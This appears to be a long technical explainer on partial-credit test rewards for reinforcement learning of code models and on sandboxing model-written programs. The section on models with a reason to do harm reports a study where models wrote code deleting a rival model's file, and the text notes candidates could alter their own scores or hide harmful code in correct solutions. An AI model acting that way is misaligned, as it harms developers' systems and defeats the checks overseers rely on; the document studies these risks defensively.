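A fraction also depends on how many tests of each kind the suite contains. *Beyond Binary* describes a problem that it calls cardinality bias, after the mathematical term for the number of items in a set. To derive it, let *s*<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if candidate *i* passes test *j* and 0 otherwise, and let *w*<sub>j</sub> be the weight of test *j*. The reward is then

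$$r_i = \sum_j w_j\, s_{ij}.$$

For the plain fraction, every weight is 1 divided by the number of tests. The average reward of a group of *N* candidates is

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_j w_j\, s_{ij} = \sum_j w_j \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_{ij}\right) = \sum_j w_j\, \rho_j,$$

where ρ<sub>j</sub> is the test's own pass rate, the share of candidates in the group that pass test *j*. So the group's average is a weighted sum of the pass rates of the individual tests. If most tests are easy, they supply most of the average.

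The paper illustrates this with a suite of 100 easy tests, each passed by 95% of candidates, and 10 hard tests, each passed by 20%. The average fractional reward is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.95 + 10 \times 0.20}{110} = \frac{97}{110} \approx 0.88,$$

and the easy tests supply 95 of the 97 points. A candidate that passes every easy test and no hard one scores 100/110, or about 0.91, which is above average. A candidate that passes 90 easy tests and 5 hard ones scores 95/110, or about 0.86. Training therefore discourages it, even though it passes half the hard tests and the average candidate passes only a fifth of them.

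A high average isn't harmful in itself, because easy tests raise the candidates' rewards along with it. Subtracting the average from a candidate's reward gives

$$r_i - \bar r = \sum_j w_j\,(s_{ij} - \rho_j).$$

If every candidate passes a test, both terms in the brackets are 1 and the test has no effect on this difference. Easy tests therefore matter only when a few candidates fail them. Averaged over the group, a test raises or lowers a candidate's score relative to the others by 2*w*ρ(1 - ρ). Leaving out the weight w, which is the same for all tests, this is 0.095 for each easy test in the example and 0.32 for each hard one. One hard test counts for more than three easy ones, but the 100 easy tests together still outweigh the 10 hard ones by 9.5 to 3.2. If 99% of candidates passed each easy test, the easy tests would total about 2, less than the 3.2 for the hard ones.

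These totals treat the tests separately, but a program that crashes on every input fails all the easy tests together, which makes their combined effect larger.

### How skewed real test suites are

*Beyond Binary* measured the difficulty of tests in TACO, a large collection of programming problems, before training began. It counted a test as easy if more than 80% of the programs written by Qwen3-8B passed it. For 53% of the problems, over 90% of the tests were easy. The same was true of 58% of the problems in CodeContests, another collection, and 57% of a sample of 10,000 problems from DeepCoder's training data. As training went on, many tests of medium difficulty became easy too.

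This confirms that easy tests are common, but the size of the bias is harder to judge. The 80% threshold counts a test as easy whether one candidate in six fails it or none do, but a test that every candidate passes has no effect on the comparison within a group. The skew also depends on the model, since a suite that is mostly easy for Qwen3-8B may be hard for a weaker model.

In bug fixing, the suite usually contains many tests of features that already worked and only a few of the requested change. Xu and colleagues found that most tests in R2E-Gym, a set of bug-fixing tasks from Python projects, pass on nearly all of a model's patches. Even when such tests can't change the ranking, they can weaken the signal. Suppose the candidates with pass rates of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 were judged on ten tests, and 90 tests that all four pass are added. The rates become 0.92, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. GRPO's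 advantages stay the same because it divides by the standard deviation of the rates, but the best candidate's RLOO advantage drops from +0.40 to +0.04. The other RLOO advantages also shrink tenfold, so the problem has a tenth of its former influence on the model.

The imbalance also makes it risky to change anything. In a suite with 95 tests that already pass and 5 that the fix should make pass, a patch that does nothing scores 0.95, while one that fixes 3 of the 5 but breaks 8 others scores 0.90. Xu and colleagues measured this effect by comparing each patch with the original project. On average, patches that broke more than they fixed lost 3.71 times the fractional reward gained by patches that fixed more than they broke. When counting what a patch fixed or broke, they treated repeated versions of a test as one.

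In the run with the plain fraction, patches that left the pass rate unchanged received 58.3% of the total positive advantage. A patch can earn this credit without fixing anything if other patches in its group lower the pass rate. But the figure comes from around step 50, near the end of a run that was going badly. By then the model may already have learned to make few changes, so this pattern could be a result of the problem as well as a cause.

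### Weighting tests and counting behaviours

One remedy is to give hard tests more weight. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that manage computing infrastructure, weights each check by the share of recorded attempts that failed it, plus 0.1. An attempt that passes seven of eight checks but fails the hardest one scores about 0.53, compared with 0.875 with equal weights.

Weights like these reduce the influence of each easy test, but many easy tests together can still outweigh the hard ones. *Beyond Binary* shows this with the same suite of 100 easy and 10 hard tests, now with a weight of 0.15 for each easy test and 0.67 for each hard one. A candidate that passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones scores 90 × 0.15 = 13.5, while one that passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones scores 50 × 0.15 + 5 × 0.67 = 10.85. The paper treats this order as a mistake and corrects it by also reducing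 a test's weight when many others have similar difficulty. It isn't obvious that the second candidate should score higher, though, since it fails half of the tests that almost every other candidate passes.

A count can mislead for reasons other than difficulty. Xu and colleagues give a real example from pandas, a Python library for working with tables. The task was to show a warning when someone uses any of three old classes, remove those classes from a public list of names, and keep an existing function working. Three of the nine tests check the warning, one for each class. One test checks the list, one checks the function, and all eight patches in the group pass the remaining four.

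One patch adds the warnings but gets the list wrong and breaks the function. It passes seven tests, for a score of 0.78. Another handles the list and the function correctly but doesn't add the warnings. It passes six tests, for a score of 0.67. The first patch gets only one of the three behaviours right, yet it scores higher than the second, which gets two right, only because the test author wrote the same check three times. When Xu and colleagues merged tests that gave identical results on all eight patches, and gave more weight to tests that fewer distinct patches passed, the scores became 0.375 and 0.625. An all-or-nothing reward gives both patches 0.

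## Do models trained on partial credit solve more problems?

The most careful comparison so far found that rewarding the plain fraction of tests passed didn't produce a better model than an all-or-nothing reward did. Several modified forms of partial credit have done better, but mostly in experiments by the researchers who designed them. The results may depend on how often the model already solves its training problems, how many attempts it gets, and whether it earns extra reward for passing every test.

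### A direct comparison on contest problems

Li and colleagues trained three open models with each reward and kept the other settings the same. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B reason at length before they answer, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct doesn't. The 3,521 training problems came from LiveCodeBench and from LeetCode, a website for practising interview questions. Each run took 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 candidates per problem, so the model met each problem about 14 times. They then tested the models on 403 other problems:

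| Model and method | pass@1, all-or-nothing | pass@1, fraction | pass@16, all-or-nothing | pass@16, fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

The two rewards give nearly the same pass@1, except on Qwen3-4B, where it is 2.2 points lower with the fraction reward. Pass@16 is about 2 points lower with the fraction reward in every row, a difference of about eight of the 403 problems.

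Li and colleagues give one result for each combination and don't report repeating any run with a different random seed. The fraction lost all four comparisons at pass@16, which is some evidence of a real effect. But four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, and these comparisons aren't fully independent because they use the same test problems. It's safer to conclude that training on the fraction didn't help than that it did harm.

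Rewarding the fraction of tests passed sped up early learning under GRPO, but the run with all-or-nothing rewards later caught up. The early advantage was much weaker under RLOO. Partial credit might therefore still help a developer who is limited to a short GRPO run.

The run trained on the fraction of tests passed and the run trained on all-or-nothing scoring solved mostly the same problems, which suggests that partial credit taught the model to solve few problems that were otherwise out of reach. With the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model under GRPO, both runs solved the same 2,650 training problems and failed the same 774. The fraction run alone solved another 45, and the all-or-nothing run alone solved another 52. On the test problems, the fraction run alone solved 8 and the all-or-nothing run alone solved 15.

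Li and colleagues also tried two variants on this model. Weighting harder tests more heavily resulted in 40.4% at pass@1 and 55.3% at pass@16. Using the fraction of tests passed as the reward for the first 256 steps and then switching to the all-or-nothing reward resulted in 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on its first reasoning model, describes a similar result. The developers were discarding many groups because all the candidates in a group had the same reward, and they hoped that rewarding the fraction of tests passed would make those groups useful. After 250 steps, the model trained on the fraction scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench than the one trained on the all-or-nothing reward, and its answers had lengthened more slowly. The developers kept the all-or-nothing reward.

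### Does partial credit push towards correct programs?

To find out why the extra signal didn't help, Li and colleagues studied groups with no full pass, which are the ones partial credit is supposed to rescue. They took an early version of the model from a GRPO run with the fraction. They then found 392 problems on which all 16 of its candidates failed but a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, could write a full pass. For each problem, they made one small training update from the 16 failed candidates and measured whether it made DeepSeek-R1's program more likely:

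$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y_{\text{full}} \mid x) - \log \pi_{\theta}(y_{\text{full}} \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the problem, *y*<sub>full</sub> is the program known to pass every test, and π<sub>θ</sub> and π<sub>θ'</sub> give the probability that the model writes that program before and after the update. A positive Δ means the update made the model more likely to write this correct program.

Δ was close to zero. When the researchers added a rewritten version of the full pass to the group with a reward of 1, Δ became clearly more positive under both types of reward. This is unsurprising, since the model was then training on a near copy of the program whose probability they measured.

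The all-or-nothing reward has no effect in these groups, so a Δ near zero is no worse. The probe can therefore explain why the fraction didn't help in the end, but not why it might hurt. It also measures only a single step towards a single correct program, while a problem may have many correct programs and small effects can add up over hundreds of steps. Some useful effects probably did add up, because the fraction sped up early learning in the same setup.

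The overall push was weak partly because candidates in the same group pushed in opposite directions. One problem gives a grid of whole numbers and asks for a new grid in which each entry is the product of all the *other* entries, modulo 12345. One candidate relied on dividing enormous whole numbers and passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another was closer to the reference solution but had a logical error and passed fewer tests, so training on the fraction of tests passed favoured the slow program.

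To see how common this was, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed candidate with the one that passed every test. They counted a candidate as helpful if a small change could plausibly fix it, and as harmful if it used a different algorithm, relied on a rule of thumb that happened to fit the tests, or was too slow. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds. In 116 of those (36.5%), the best-scoring harmful candidate passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one. In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), training encouraged at least one harmful candidate and discouraged at least one helpful one.

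A model supplied all these labels, and its instructions included each candidate's pass rate. When the researchers removed the pass rate, the share of groups with conflicting pushes fell from 57.4% to 41.9%. When they instead told DeepSeek-R1 to label a program harmful only on strong evidence, the share fell to 21.7%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the share ranged from 21.5% to 26.6%, depending on the instructions. The share of groups in which a harmful candidate scored highest varied less, from 28.8% to 37.4% across both judges.

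That steadier figure is also more informative, because one misplaced candidate of each kind in a group of 16 counts as a conflict, so conflicts would be common even if the pass rate were a fairly good guide. In nearly two thirds of the groups with both kinds, the best helpful candidate scored at least as high as the best harmful one. The pass rate is therefore right more often than it's wrong, but it errs often enough that the pushes could largely cancel.

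### Correcting for the number of easy tests

*Beyond Binary* makes the case for partial credit, though not for the plain fraction. Its method, VeRPO, changes how much each test counts and adds a separate reward for passing all of them. The weight of test *j* is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha\rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j) + \delta}, \qquad \hat N(\rho_j) = \sum_{k} e^{-(\rho_j-\rho_k)^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where ρ<sub>j</sub> is the share of the group's programs that pass the test. The top of the fraction gives hard tests more weight, and the researchers set α to 2. The term *N̂* is roughly the number of tests in the suite that are about as difficult as test *j*, and σ determines how close in difficulty they have to be. The small constant δ prevents division by zero.

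Dividing by *N̂* is meant to remove cardinality bias, in which many easy tests outweigh a few hard ones. In the earlier example of 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones, difficulty weighting alone gives the easy tests a combined weight of 15 and the hard ones 6.7. *N̂* is about 100 for the easy tests and 10 for the hard ones, so dividing by it reduces the combined weights to 0.15 and 0.67. A candidate that passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones then scores 0.135, while one that passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones scores 0.41.

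This makes the reward depend heavily on a few tests. If the suite had only one hard test, that test would weigh more than four times as much as the 100 easy ones together. That's useful if the test checks an important case, but a test can also be hard because its stored answer is wrong.

VeRPO's separate reward for a full pass is 0.95<sup>*t*</sup>, where *t* is the number of attempts the model needed. A failure gets 0. The method subtracts the group's average from each reward and adds the two results, without dividing by the standard deviation. For simplicity, suppose that the partial credit is the plain fraction and a full pass earns exactly 1. In the earlier group with pass rates of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the advantages would be:

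| Pass rate | From partial credit | From the all-tests reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +0.25 | +0.75 | +1.00 |
| 0.9 | +0.15 | -0.25 | -0.10 |
| 0.9 | +0.15 | -0.25 | -0.10 |
| 0.2 | -0.55 | -0.25 | -0.80 |

Training on the fraction alone would make the two programs that fail a test more likely. With the all-tests reward added, training makes them slightly less likely and favours the full pass much more strongly. If no candidate in a group passes every test, they all get an all-tests reward of 0, and the update depends only on partial credit.

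### How much of VeRPO's gain comes from partial credit?

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 problems from TACO. In their main comparison of reward designs, the model could make up to four attempts at a problem. They measured pass@1 on several benchmarks, including a set of problems from the contest site Codeforces:

| Reward | Codeforces problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing baseline | 31.61 |
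| Plain fraction | 29.41 |
| Difficulty weighting | 35.23 |
| Difficulty weighting with density correction (division by *N̂*) | 37.62 |
| VeRPO's all-tests reward, no partial credit | 34.68 |
| Full VeRPO | 40.44 |

Full VeRPO beats the baseline by 8.83 points, but about 3 of those points remain when partial credit is removed. They may come from giving a lower reward when the model needs more attempts, or from not dividing by the standard deviation, since restoring that division in full VeRPO lowered its score to 38.05%.

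Combining the all-tests reward with the plain fraction or with difficulty weighting gave scores between 35.1% and 35.8%, at most about a point above the all-tests reward alone. The density-corrected weights added 5.76 points. These results match Li and colleagues' finding that the plain fraction adds little, and they suggest that the correction matters more than partial credit itself.

The paper's description of these results doesn't quite match its numbers. It says the plain fraction and difficulty weighting, each used alone, fall below the all-or-nothing baseline, especially on harder benchmarks such as Codeforces. But difficulty weighting scored 35.23% on Codeforces, 3.62 points above the baseline. On LiveCodeBench, the plain fraction (29.64%) and difficulty weighting (30.28%) both scored slightly below the baseline (30.50%).

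The gain also varies a lot between settings. VeRPO's average gain across six benchmarks was 1.26 points when the model had one attempt in both training and testing, and 3.12 points when it had up to four. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the Codeforces gain shrank from 8.83 points to 2.86, while the LiveCodeBench gain grew from 2.57 to 6.29. Some of this variation could be luck, and the paper doesn't report repeated training runs that would show how much.

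### Making later or harder tests count more

Fu and colleagues found a large benefit from partial credit on a model closely related to one that Li and colleagues used. Using GRPO on Qwen3-4B-2507, a later release of Qwen3-4B, they compared their squared reward with an unsquared version and with an all-or-nothing reward. The scores are pass@1 on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems:

| Training | October 2024 to January 2025 | January to March 2025 |
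|---|---|---|
| None | 62.65 | 55.21 |
| All-or-nothing | 64.22 | 55.36 |
| Share passed before first failure | 68.23 | 59.86 |
| The same share, squared | 70.40 | 61.57 |

Squaring makes later tests worth more. In a suite of ten, the second pass adds 0.03 to the reward and the tenth adds 0.19. In the group with pass rates of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, with every failure at the end of the suite, squaring raises the full pass's GRPO advantage from +0.78 to +0.91 and lowers that of each program at 0.9 from +0.47 to +0.39. Squaring therefore keeps partial credit for groups without a full pass, but encourages incomplete programs somewhat less when a group has one.

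The all-or-nothing reward barely improved the model in this experiment, and the training data may be why. Nearly half of the 8,692 examples asked the model to revise an earlier program rather than write a new one, and in 3,822 of them the earlier program was wrong. Some of these examples described a failed test, but others only told the model to check its work. Fu and colleagues note that successful corrections are rare without information about the failure. With only eight candidates per group, all of them would often fail, and an all-or-nothing reward would give no signal.

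The scores are averages over 16 evaluation runs, which reduces the noise from sampling answers, but the paper doesn't report repeating the training. The squared and unsquared rewards differ by about two points, which is only three or four problems in each set, so that difference is less convincing than the gap of at least four points between the unsquared and all-or-nothing rewards.

*MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's report on an open reasoning model, groups tests by difficulty instead of relying on their order. The idea comes from the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants can earn points for solving part of a problem. The developers estimate a test's difficulty from how often programs pass it and give each group a share of the reward. Under their soft scheme, a program earns an equal share of a group's points for each test it passes. Under their strict scheme, it earns a group's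 points only if it passes every test in that group and in all easier groups.

Suppose a problem has 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones, and each group is worth half the reward. A candidate that passes all the easy tests and five hard ones scores 0.75 under the soft scheme and 0.5 under the strict one. If it also fails one easy test, the soft reward hardly changes, but the strict reward drops to 0. Like VeRPO's density correction, both schemes keep the easy tests from dominating the reward just because there are more of them.

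MiMo's developers compared both schemes with a baseline that ignores test difficulty. Li and colleagues describe this as only a brief evaluation within a much larger training recipe. Their own variant, which gives extra weight to hard tests, is modelled on MiMo, but they call it an approximation because MiMo's developers hadn't published some key details.

That variant is also a weak test of difficulty weighting in general. It usually labels tests as easy, medium or hard by ranking them within each suite. If programs nearly always pass 99 of 100 tests and rarely pass the last one, about a third of the suite can still be labelled hard. The labels also come from three models' attempts and stay fixed, whereas VeRPO recalculates difficulty from the current group. The variant's failure therefore doesn't show that VeRPO's weights would fail.

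### Problems the model can't solve at all

Partial credit should matter most when the model never produces a full pass. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) introduces DELTA, a benchmark of synthetic programming problems grouped into families. The untrained model fails on some of these families even after many attempts.

The researchers used partial credit as a warm-up for these families. Li and colleagues describe the training as starting with the pass rate and then switching to the all-or-nothing reward. After a long period with almost no reward, the models abruptly rose to near-perfect accuracy. The researchers also tried reusing earlier attempts and ordering the problems by difficulty, so the warm-up may not explain all of the improvement.

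Li and colleagues gained nothing from a similar switch, but their model needed a warm-up much less. Trained with the all-or-nothing reward throughout, it ended up solving 2,702 of its 3,521 training problems. Problems in a synthetic family are also built to be alike, so a useful step on one is more likely to help with the rest than it would be with contest problems, which have less in common.

In *Selective Left-Shift*, Samaraweera, Supun and Perera (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write programs in less common languages, including Julia. They based the reward mainly on the fraction of tests passed, but discarded every group in which no candidate earned the maximum test reward. They worried that training on such groups would reinforce the least bad program, for instance one that always prints a common answer. But these are the groups that partial credit was supposed to make useful for training.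 Without them, the fraction only ranks the failures in groups that already contain a success.

They didn't test the rule separately, but they did test the choice of problems. After training on problems near the limit of its ability, the model solved 68.6% of a Julia benchmark, compared with 52.2% after training on problems of random difficulty. This 16.4-point gap is larger than any of the differences between rewards above. It comes from a different benchmark and language, but it suggests that developers may be able to avoid many zero-signal groups by choosing better problems, without changing the reward.

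### What could reconcile the results

How often models pass every test explains part of the pattern. Partial credit seems to help when full passes are absent, as in DELTA, or probably rare, as in many of Fu and colleagues' revision examples. It made little difference for Li and colleagues, whose models could solve most of their training problems. But the rarity of full passes can't be the whole explanation, because in the VeRPO experiments, models trained on the plain fraction scored lower on Codeforces than those trained on the all-or-nothing reward, even though that reward gave no signal in most groups.

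Some of VeRPO's gain may come from how it rewards repeated attempts. When a model writes several programs for one problem, VeRPO gives each program its own partial credit, while the all-or-nothing baseline gives one reward to the whole series. VeRPO can therefore encourage a revision that passes more tests and discourage one that passes fewer. Its average gain is smaller when the model gets only one attempt, which would fit this explanation.

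The choice of model probably matters less than the other settings. Li and colleagues found that partial credit lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 2.2 points, while Fu and colleagues found that unsquared partial credit raised its successor's score by about four points, but their setups also differed in many other ways. Fu and colleagues also trained the original Qwen3-4B, which then solved 48.8% of 175 LiveCodeBench problems from early 2025. After Li and colleagues' all-or-nothing training, the same base model solved 37.7% of what appear to be the same problems. Li and colleagues sampled answers with more randomness, which may account for some of that gap.

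An extra reward for passing every test also seems important. In the VeRPO experiments, models trained on the plain fraction alone scored below the baseline, but models trained on the fraction combined with the all-tests reward scored above it. The squared reward also favors full passes, because it increases the difference between a full pass and a near miss.

For bug fixing, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) uses a stricter combination. If a change breaks any test that passed before, the reward is 0. Otherwise, it's the fraction of the requested checks that now pass. An agent that satisfies 3 of 12 checks without breaking anything gets 0.25, while one that satisfies all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing tests gets 0. A patch that does nothing no longer gets a high score. The paper's argument for partial credit is that it provides extra signal. Li and colleagues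 found that such a signal doesn't guarantee a better model, though they tested only contest-style problems and say that software agents may behave differently.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could separate these explanations with one base model and two sets of training problems. Before training, they would sample perhaps 256 candidates for each problem. One set would contain problems where a few candidates passed every test, and the other, problems where none did. They would then train the model separately on each set with each of four rewards: all-or-nothing, the plain fraction, the fraction plus a reward for passing every test, and density-corrected weights plus that same reward.

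Each run should use the same amount of computation, and the researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each reward. They should run each setup at least five times, for a total of at least 40 runs. If results typically vary by about one point from run to run, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The researchers could then detect a real difference of two points, but not one of 0.3 points, like some of those in Li and colleagues' table.

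For a fair comparison, one version of all-or-nothing training should replace each zero-signal group with a group from another problem, since developers can do that without partial credit. The main runs should give the model one attempt per problem. A follow-up with several attempts should include a baseline that rewards each program separately, with 0 for a failure and 1 for a full pass.

If partial credit helps by providing a signal where there was none, rewarding the plain fraction of tests passed should improve results on problems where no program passed every test. If only the density-corrected weights help, the number of easy tests was probably the obstacle. If the benefit appears only with several attempts and disappears once the baseline rewards each program separately, it came from scoring the attempts separately, which all-or-nothing rewards could also do.

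## What can model-written code do to the machine that runs it?

The model wrote about 786,000 programs in each of Li and colleagues' training runs, too many for anyone to read before running them. Without restrictions, a program can do almost anything that the user who starts it can do, such as delete files, fill the memory or contact other computers.

A sandbox is an execution environment that limits what a program can read, change, use up or contact. Chen and colleagues built one for Codex because public code can be malicious and generated code is often wrong. In ordinary training, wrong code is far more common than malicious code. *Sandboxes and execution isolation*, a guide from the conference organiser AI Engineer, calls both ordinary buggy software and hostile code "untrusted" because both need the same limits. If one candidate in 100,000 deleted the wrong file, a training run of this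 size would include about eight such programs.

### What a subprocess isolates

A process is a running program together with its memory, and a subprocess is a process that another process starts. A harness written in Python can start a candidate like this:

```python
subprocess.run(
    ["python3", "candidate.py"],
    input=test_input,
    capture_output=True,
    text=True,
    timeout=5,       # seconds
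    cwd=scratch,     # folder in which the candidate starts
    env={},          # pass on no environment variables
)
```

The operating system gives the subprocess its own memory, so a bug in the candidate can't overwrite the harness's variables or crash the harness. When the candidate ends, the harness receives an exit code, which is 0 for a normal finish and some other number for a crash.

The subprocess that runs the candidate program uses the same account and permissions as the harness. The program can therefore open the same files, including saved copies of the model, and use the same network connection. Setting `cwd` only changes the folder it starts in, and it can still open files elsewhere by their full paths. It can also stop other processes that belong to the same user, such as the training program. If it can access the checker or the stored answers, it may be able to change its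 own score.

By default, a subprocess also gets a copy of the harness's environment variables, which are named settings that often include passwords and access keys. If a model's code prints all of them, as programmers sometimes do when debugging, the keys end up in the candidate's output and perhaps in the training logs. Setting `env={}` prevents this, but the same keys may also be in a file that the account can read.

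### Harm without intent

The most common problem is an endless loop, which occupies a processor core until the time limit. A loop that also prints on every pass can do more damage, because with `capture_output=True` the harness stores the output in its own memory and can run out, even if the candidate uses very little.

A timeout may not stop everything the candidate started. When the time runs out, `subprocess.run` kills the process it launched, but any processes started by that one can keep running. If the harness runs the candidate through a command shell, the timeout may kill the shell and leave the candidate running. These leftover processes take processor time from later candidates, which can push correct programs past the time limit. A program that keeps starting copies of itself can soon make the machine too busy to start anything else.

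A candidate program can use up the machine's memory long before its time runs out. Suppose a contest problem has up to 100,000 items and a candidate builds a table with an entry for every pair. At 8 bytes per entry, the table needs 80 gigabytes. When a Linux machine runs out of memory, the operating system kills a process, which may be the harness or the training program instead of the candidate.

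In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) gave language models code-breaking puzzles and let them run Python. When the puzzles came with hints, smaller models often tried brute force, even on simple ciphers that shift each letter by a fixed number of places. Some scripts tried to list every possible solution, exhausted the memory and crashed the execution environment.

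Model-written programs can fill the disk, because the files they write remain after the programs end. One large debugging file does little harm, but a thousand can prevent the training program from saving the model. Model-written programs can also delete files by mistake, for example when a clean-up step builds a folder's path from an empty variable.

A candidate can also easily make unwanted network calls by accident. It may try to download a missing package or look up an answer on a website that the problem mentions. If hundreds of candidates do this at once, they flood the website with unplanned requests.

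### When a model has a reason to do harm

Models can also write harmful code deliberately. *The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) trained eight small open models on ordinary programming problems with an added message that gave the model a reason to misbehave. In one example, a developer named Bob complains that another team's new model will make his work worthless and mentions where that model's file is. One generated program solved the programming problem and also deleted the file.

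In the condition with the least prompting, the message gave only background information and didn't suggest any harmful action. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still wrote harmful code in 74.4% of training runs, averaged over ten kinds of harm. The other seven models ranged from 3.3% to 29.2%. These percentages don't measure how common harmful programs were, because a run counted if it contained even one. Zhang and colleagues wrote the messages to provoke this behaviour, and they expect it to be sporadic in current practice.

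In a longer run with Llama, rewarding only correct code quickly reduced the share of harmful programs, though not to zero. The model tended to write the harmful code instead of a solution, so those programs failed the tests. A more capable model could include both harmful code and a correct solution in one program and still earn the reward.

More capable systems have already caused harm outside a test. In July 2026, agents under test reached outside systems, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

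### The guard in OpenAI's HumanEval code

The code that OpenAI released with HumanEval runs each candidate in a separate process and a temporary folder. Before the candidate starts, a function named `reliability_guard` switches off more than 30 Python functions by replacing them with `None`, Python's value for "nothing". Three of the lines are:

```python
os.remove = None
os.system = None
subprocess.Popen = None
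```

The disabled functions include those that delete a file, run a shell command or start a new process. If a candidate calls one of them, Python raises an error and the candidate fails the test. This prevents many accidents with almost no loss of speed. It can also fail a harmless program, because the function that returns the name of the current folder is disabled too.

A comment in the code warns that the guard is "NOT a security sandbox". OpenAI also disabled the line that runs the model-written code, so users have to enable it after reading a second warning. Other test harnesses have since copied the guard.

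The guard can't be a security boundary, partly because its list of disabled functions is incomplete. It doesn't disable Python's `open` function, which can overwrite files, or its networking library. It also covers only Python, so a harness that also runs C++ programs needs other protection for them.

A longer list wouldn't solve the problem. Replacing a function with `None` only changes what a name refers to inside the interpreter, the program that runs Python code. The operating system still lets the process do everything it could do before. The candidate runs in the same interpreter with the same powers as the guard, so it can undo what the guard did. The harness itself undoes some of the guard's changes by saving three of the functions before the guard runs and restoring them afterwards, because it needs them to delete the temporary folder. Libraries written in other languages can also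 make requests to the operating system without using the Python functions.

A program can open a file, start a process or send data only through a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel is a much better place for a boundary because every such request goes through it and the candidate program can't simply rewrite it.

Another approach is to build an interpreter that lacks the dangerous functions. Pydantic's *Security Model* describes Monty, which runs Python code but has no operations for reading the host's files, opening network connections or starting processes. The generated code can reach only what the developer provides, and Monty's worker processes start with an almost empty environment, so they hold no keys that the code could leak.

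This prevents candidates from using libraries that depend on compiled code, as many scientific libraries do. Pydantic also says that Monty checks the running time only at certain points, so the developer should set a separate deadline outside the interpreter. By default, a worker serves up to 1,000 sessions, and a compromised worker could see later sessions until Monty replaces it. The approach also depends on the interpreter having no serious bugs, and Pydantic pays for reports of ways to escape it.

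### The layers of a sandbox

Most sandboxes combine several restrictions that the kernel enforces. A good example is Judge, which Fu, Yang and colleagues built to run programs on their generated contest tests (*Klear-CodeTest*, 2025).

Judge limits a program's processor time, memory and file sizes. No file may exceed 64 megabytes, and the stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls, may not exceed 256 megabytes. If a program exceeds a limit, the operating system ends it. The limits barely slow the program, because the kernel tracks these quantities anyway.

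These limits stop endless calculations and enormous tables, but they have gaps. A program that waits for input uses hardly any processor time, so the harness also needs a limit on elapsed time. A limit on the size of each file doesn't limit the number of files, and a thousand 64-megabyte files take up 64 gigabytes. Memory limits of this kind apply to each process separately, so a program that can start ten processes can use ten times the limit.

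Judge starts with administrator rights, which it needs to set up the other restrictions. Before it runs the candidate, it switches to an account with minimal rights, and it aborts if the switch fails. The candidate then can't change system files or stop other users' processes. Switching accounts takes very little time.

The candidate can still read any file that is open to all users, and the account alone doesn't block network access. Nor does the account protect candidates from each other if they share it. Judge appears to use the same account number for every candidate, so it has to rely on its other layers to keep them apart.

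Judge lets the candidate write to its working folder and makes everything else read-only, including the usual folder for temporary files. This prevents accidental deletions elsewhere on the machine. It doesn't keep other files private, because the candidate can still read and print any file whose permissions allow it.

**No network.** Judge gives each program its own private network with no outside connection, so the program can't download files, send data or attack another machine. This barely affects the speed of a calculation, but it breaks programs that need the network. For instance, the Python tool in the code-breaking experiments could install packages, which usually requires downloading them. Zhang and colleagues note that developers may loosen restrictions when a model needs such tools.

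*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training coding agents that avoids part of this problem. The system installs the packages the tests need in advance, so the tests don't depend on the network. A separate component with higher privileges controls the network rules, which the agent can't change.

**System-call filtering.** Judge has a list of permitted system calls for each programming language and immediately ends any program that makes a call not on the list. The list has 78 calls for C and C++ but 312 for Python, because the interpreter needs more. Linux has fewer than 400 system calls on common processors, so the Python list allows most of them. The other layers therefore matter more for Python programs.

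How much the filter slows a program depends on how it works. Judge uses `ptrace`, a Linux feature that lets one process supervise another. The program pauses at each system call while the supervisor checks the call against the list. A long calculation makes few calls, so it slows down little, but a program that prints thousands of separate lines may make thousands of calls. Another Linux feature, `seccomp`, lets the kernel check the calls itself, which is usually faster. AI Engineer describes a 2025 talk about a sandbox that combines `seccomp` with Landlock, which restricts access to files. The sandbox doesn't require administrator rights.

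Judge also monitors memory use, running time and crashes while a program runs. This lets it stop the program early.

### Judge compared with Firejail

The developers compared Judge with Firejail, a widely used Linux sandbox. They ran known Python solutions to problems from CodeContests, first on the tests that came with 8,234 problems and then on larger suites:

| Tests per problem | Solutions passed, Firejail | Solutions passed, Judge | Time, Firejail | Time, Judge |
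|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests only | 6,851 | 7,058 | 1,006 s | 902 s |
| 50 | 6,302 | 6,389 | 18,299 s | 10,642 s |
| 100 | 6,241 | 6,327 | 28,014 s | 15,514 s |

Judge was about 10% faster than Firejail on the public tests and 45% faster with 100 tests per problem. Going from 50 tests to 100 added 9,715 seconds under Firejail and 4,873 under Judge, so each extra test took about half as long under Judge. The difference matters in training, where a harness may run each of a thousand candidates on dozens of tests before the next step can begin.

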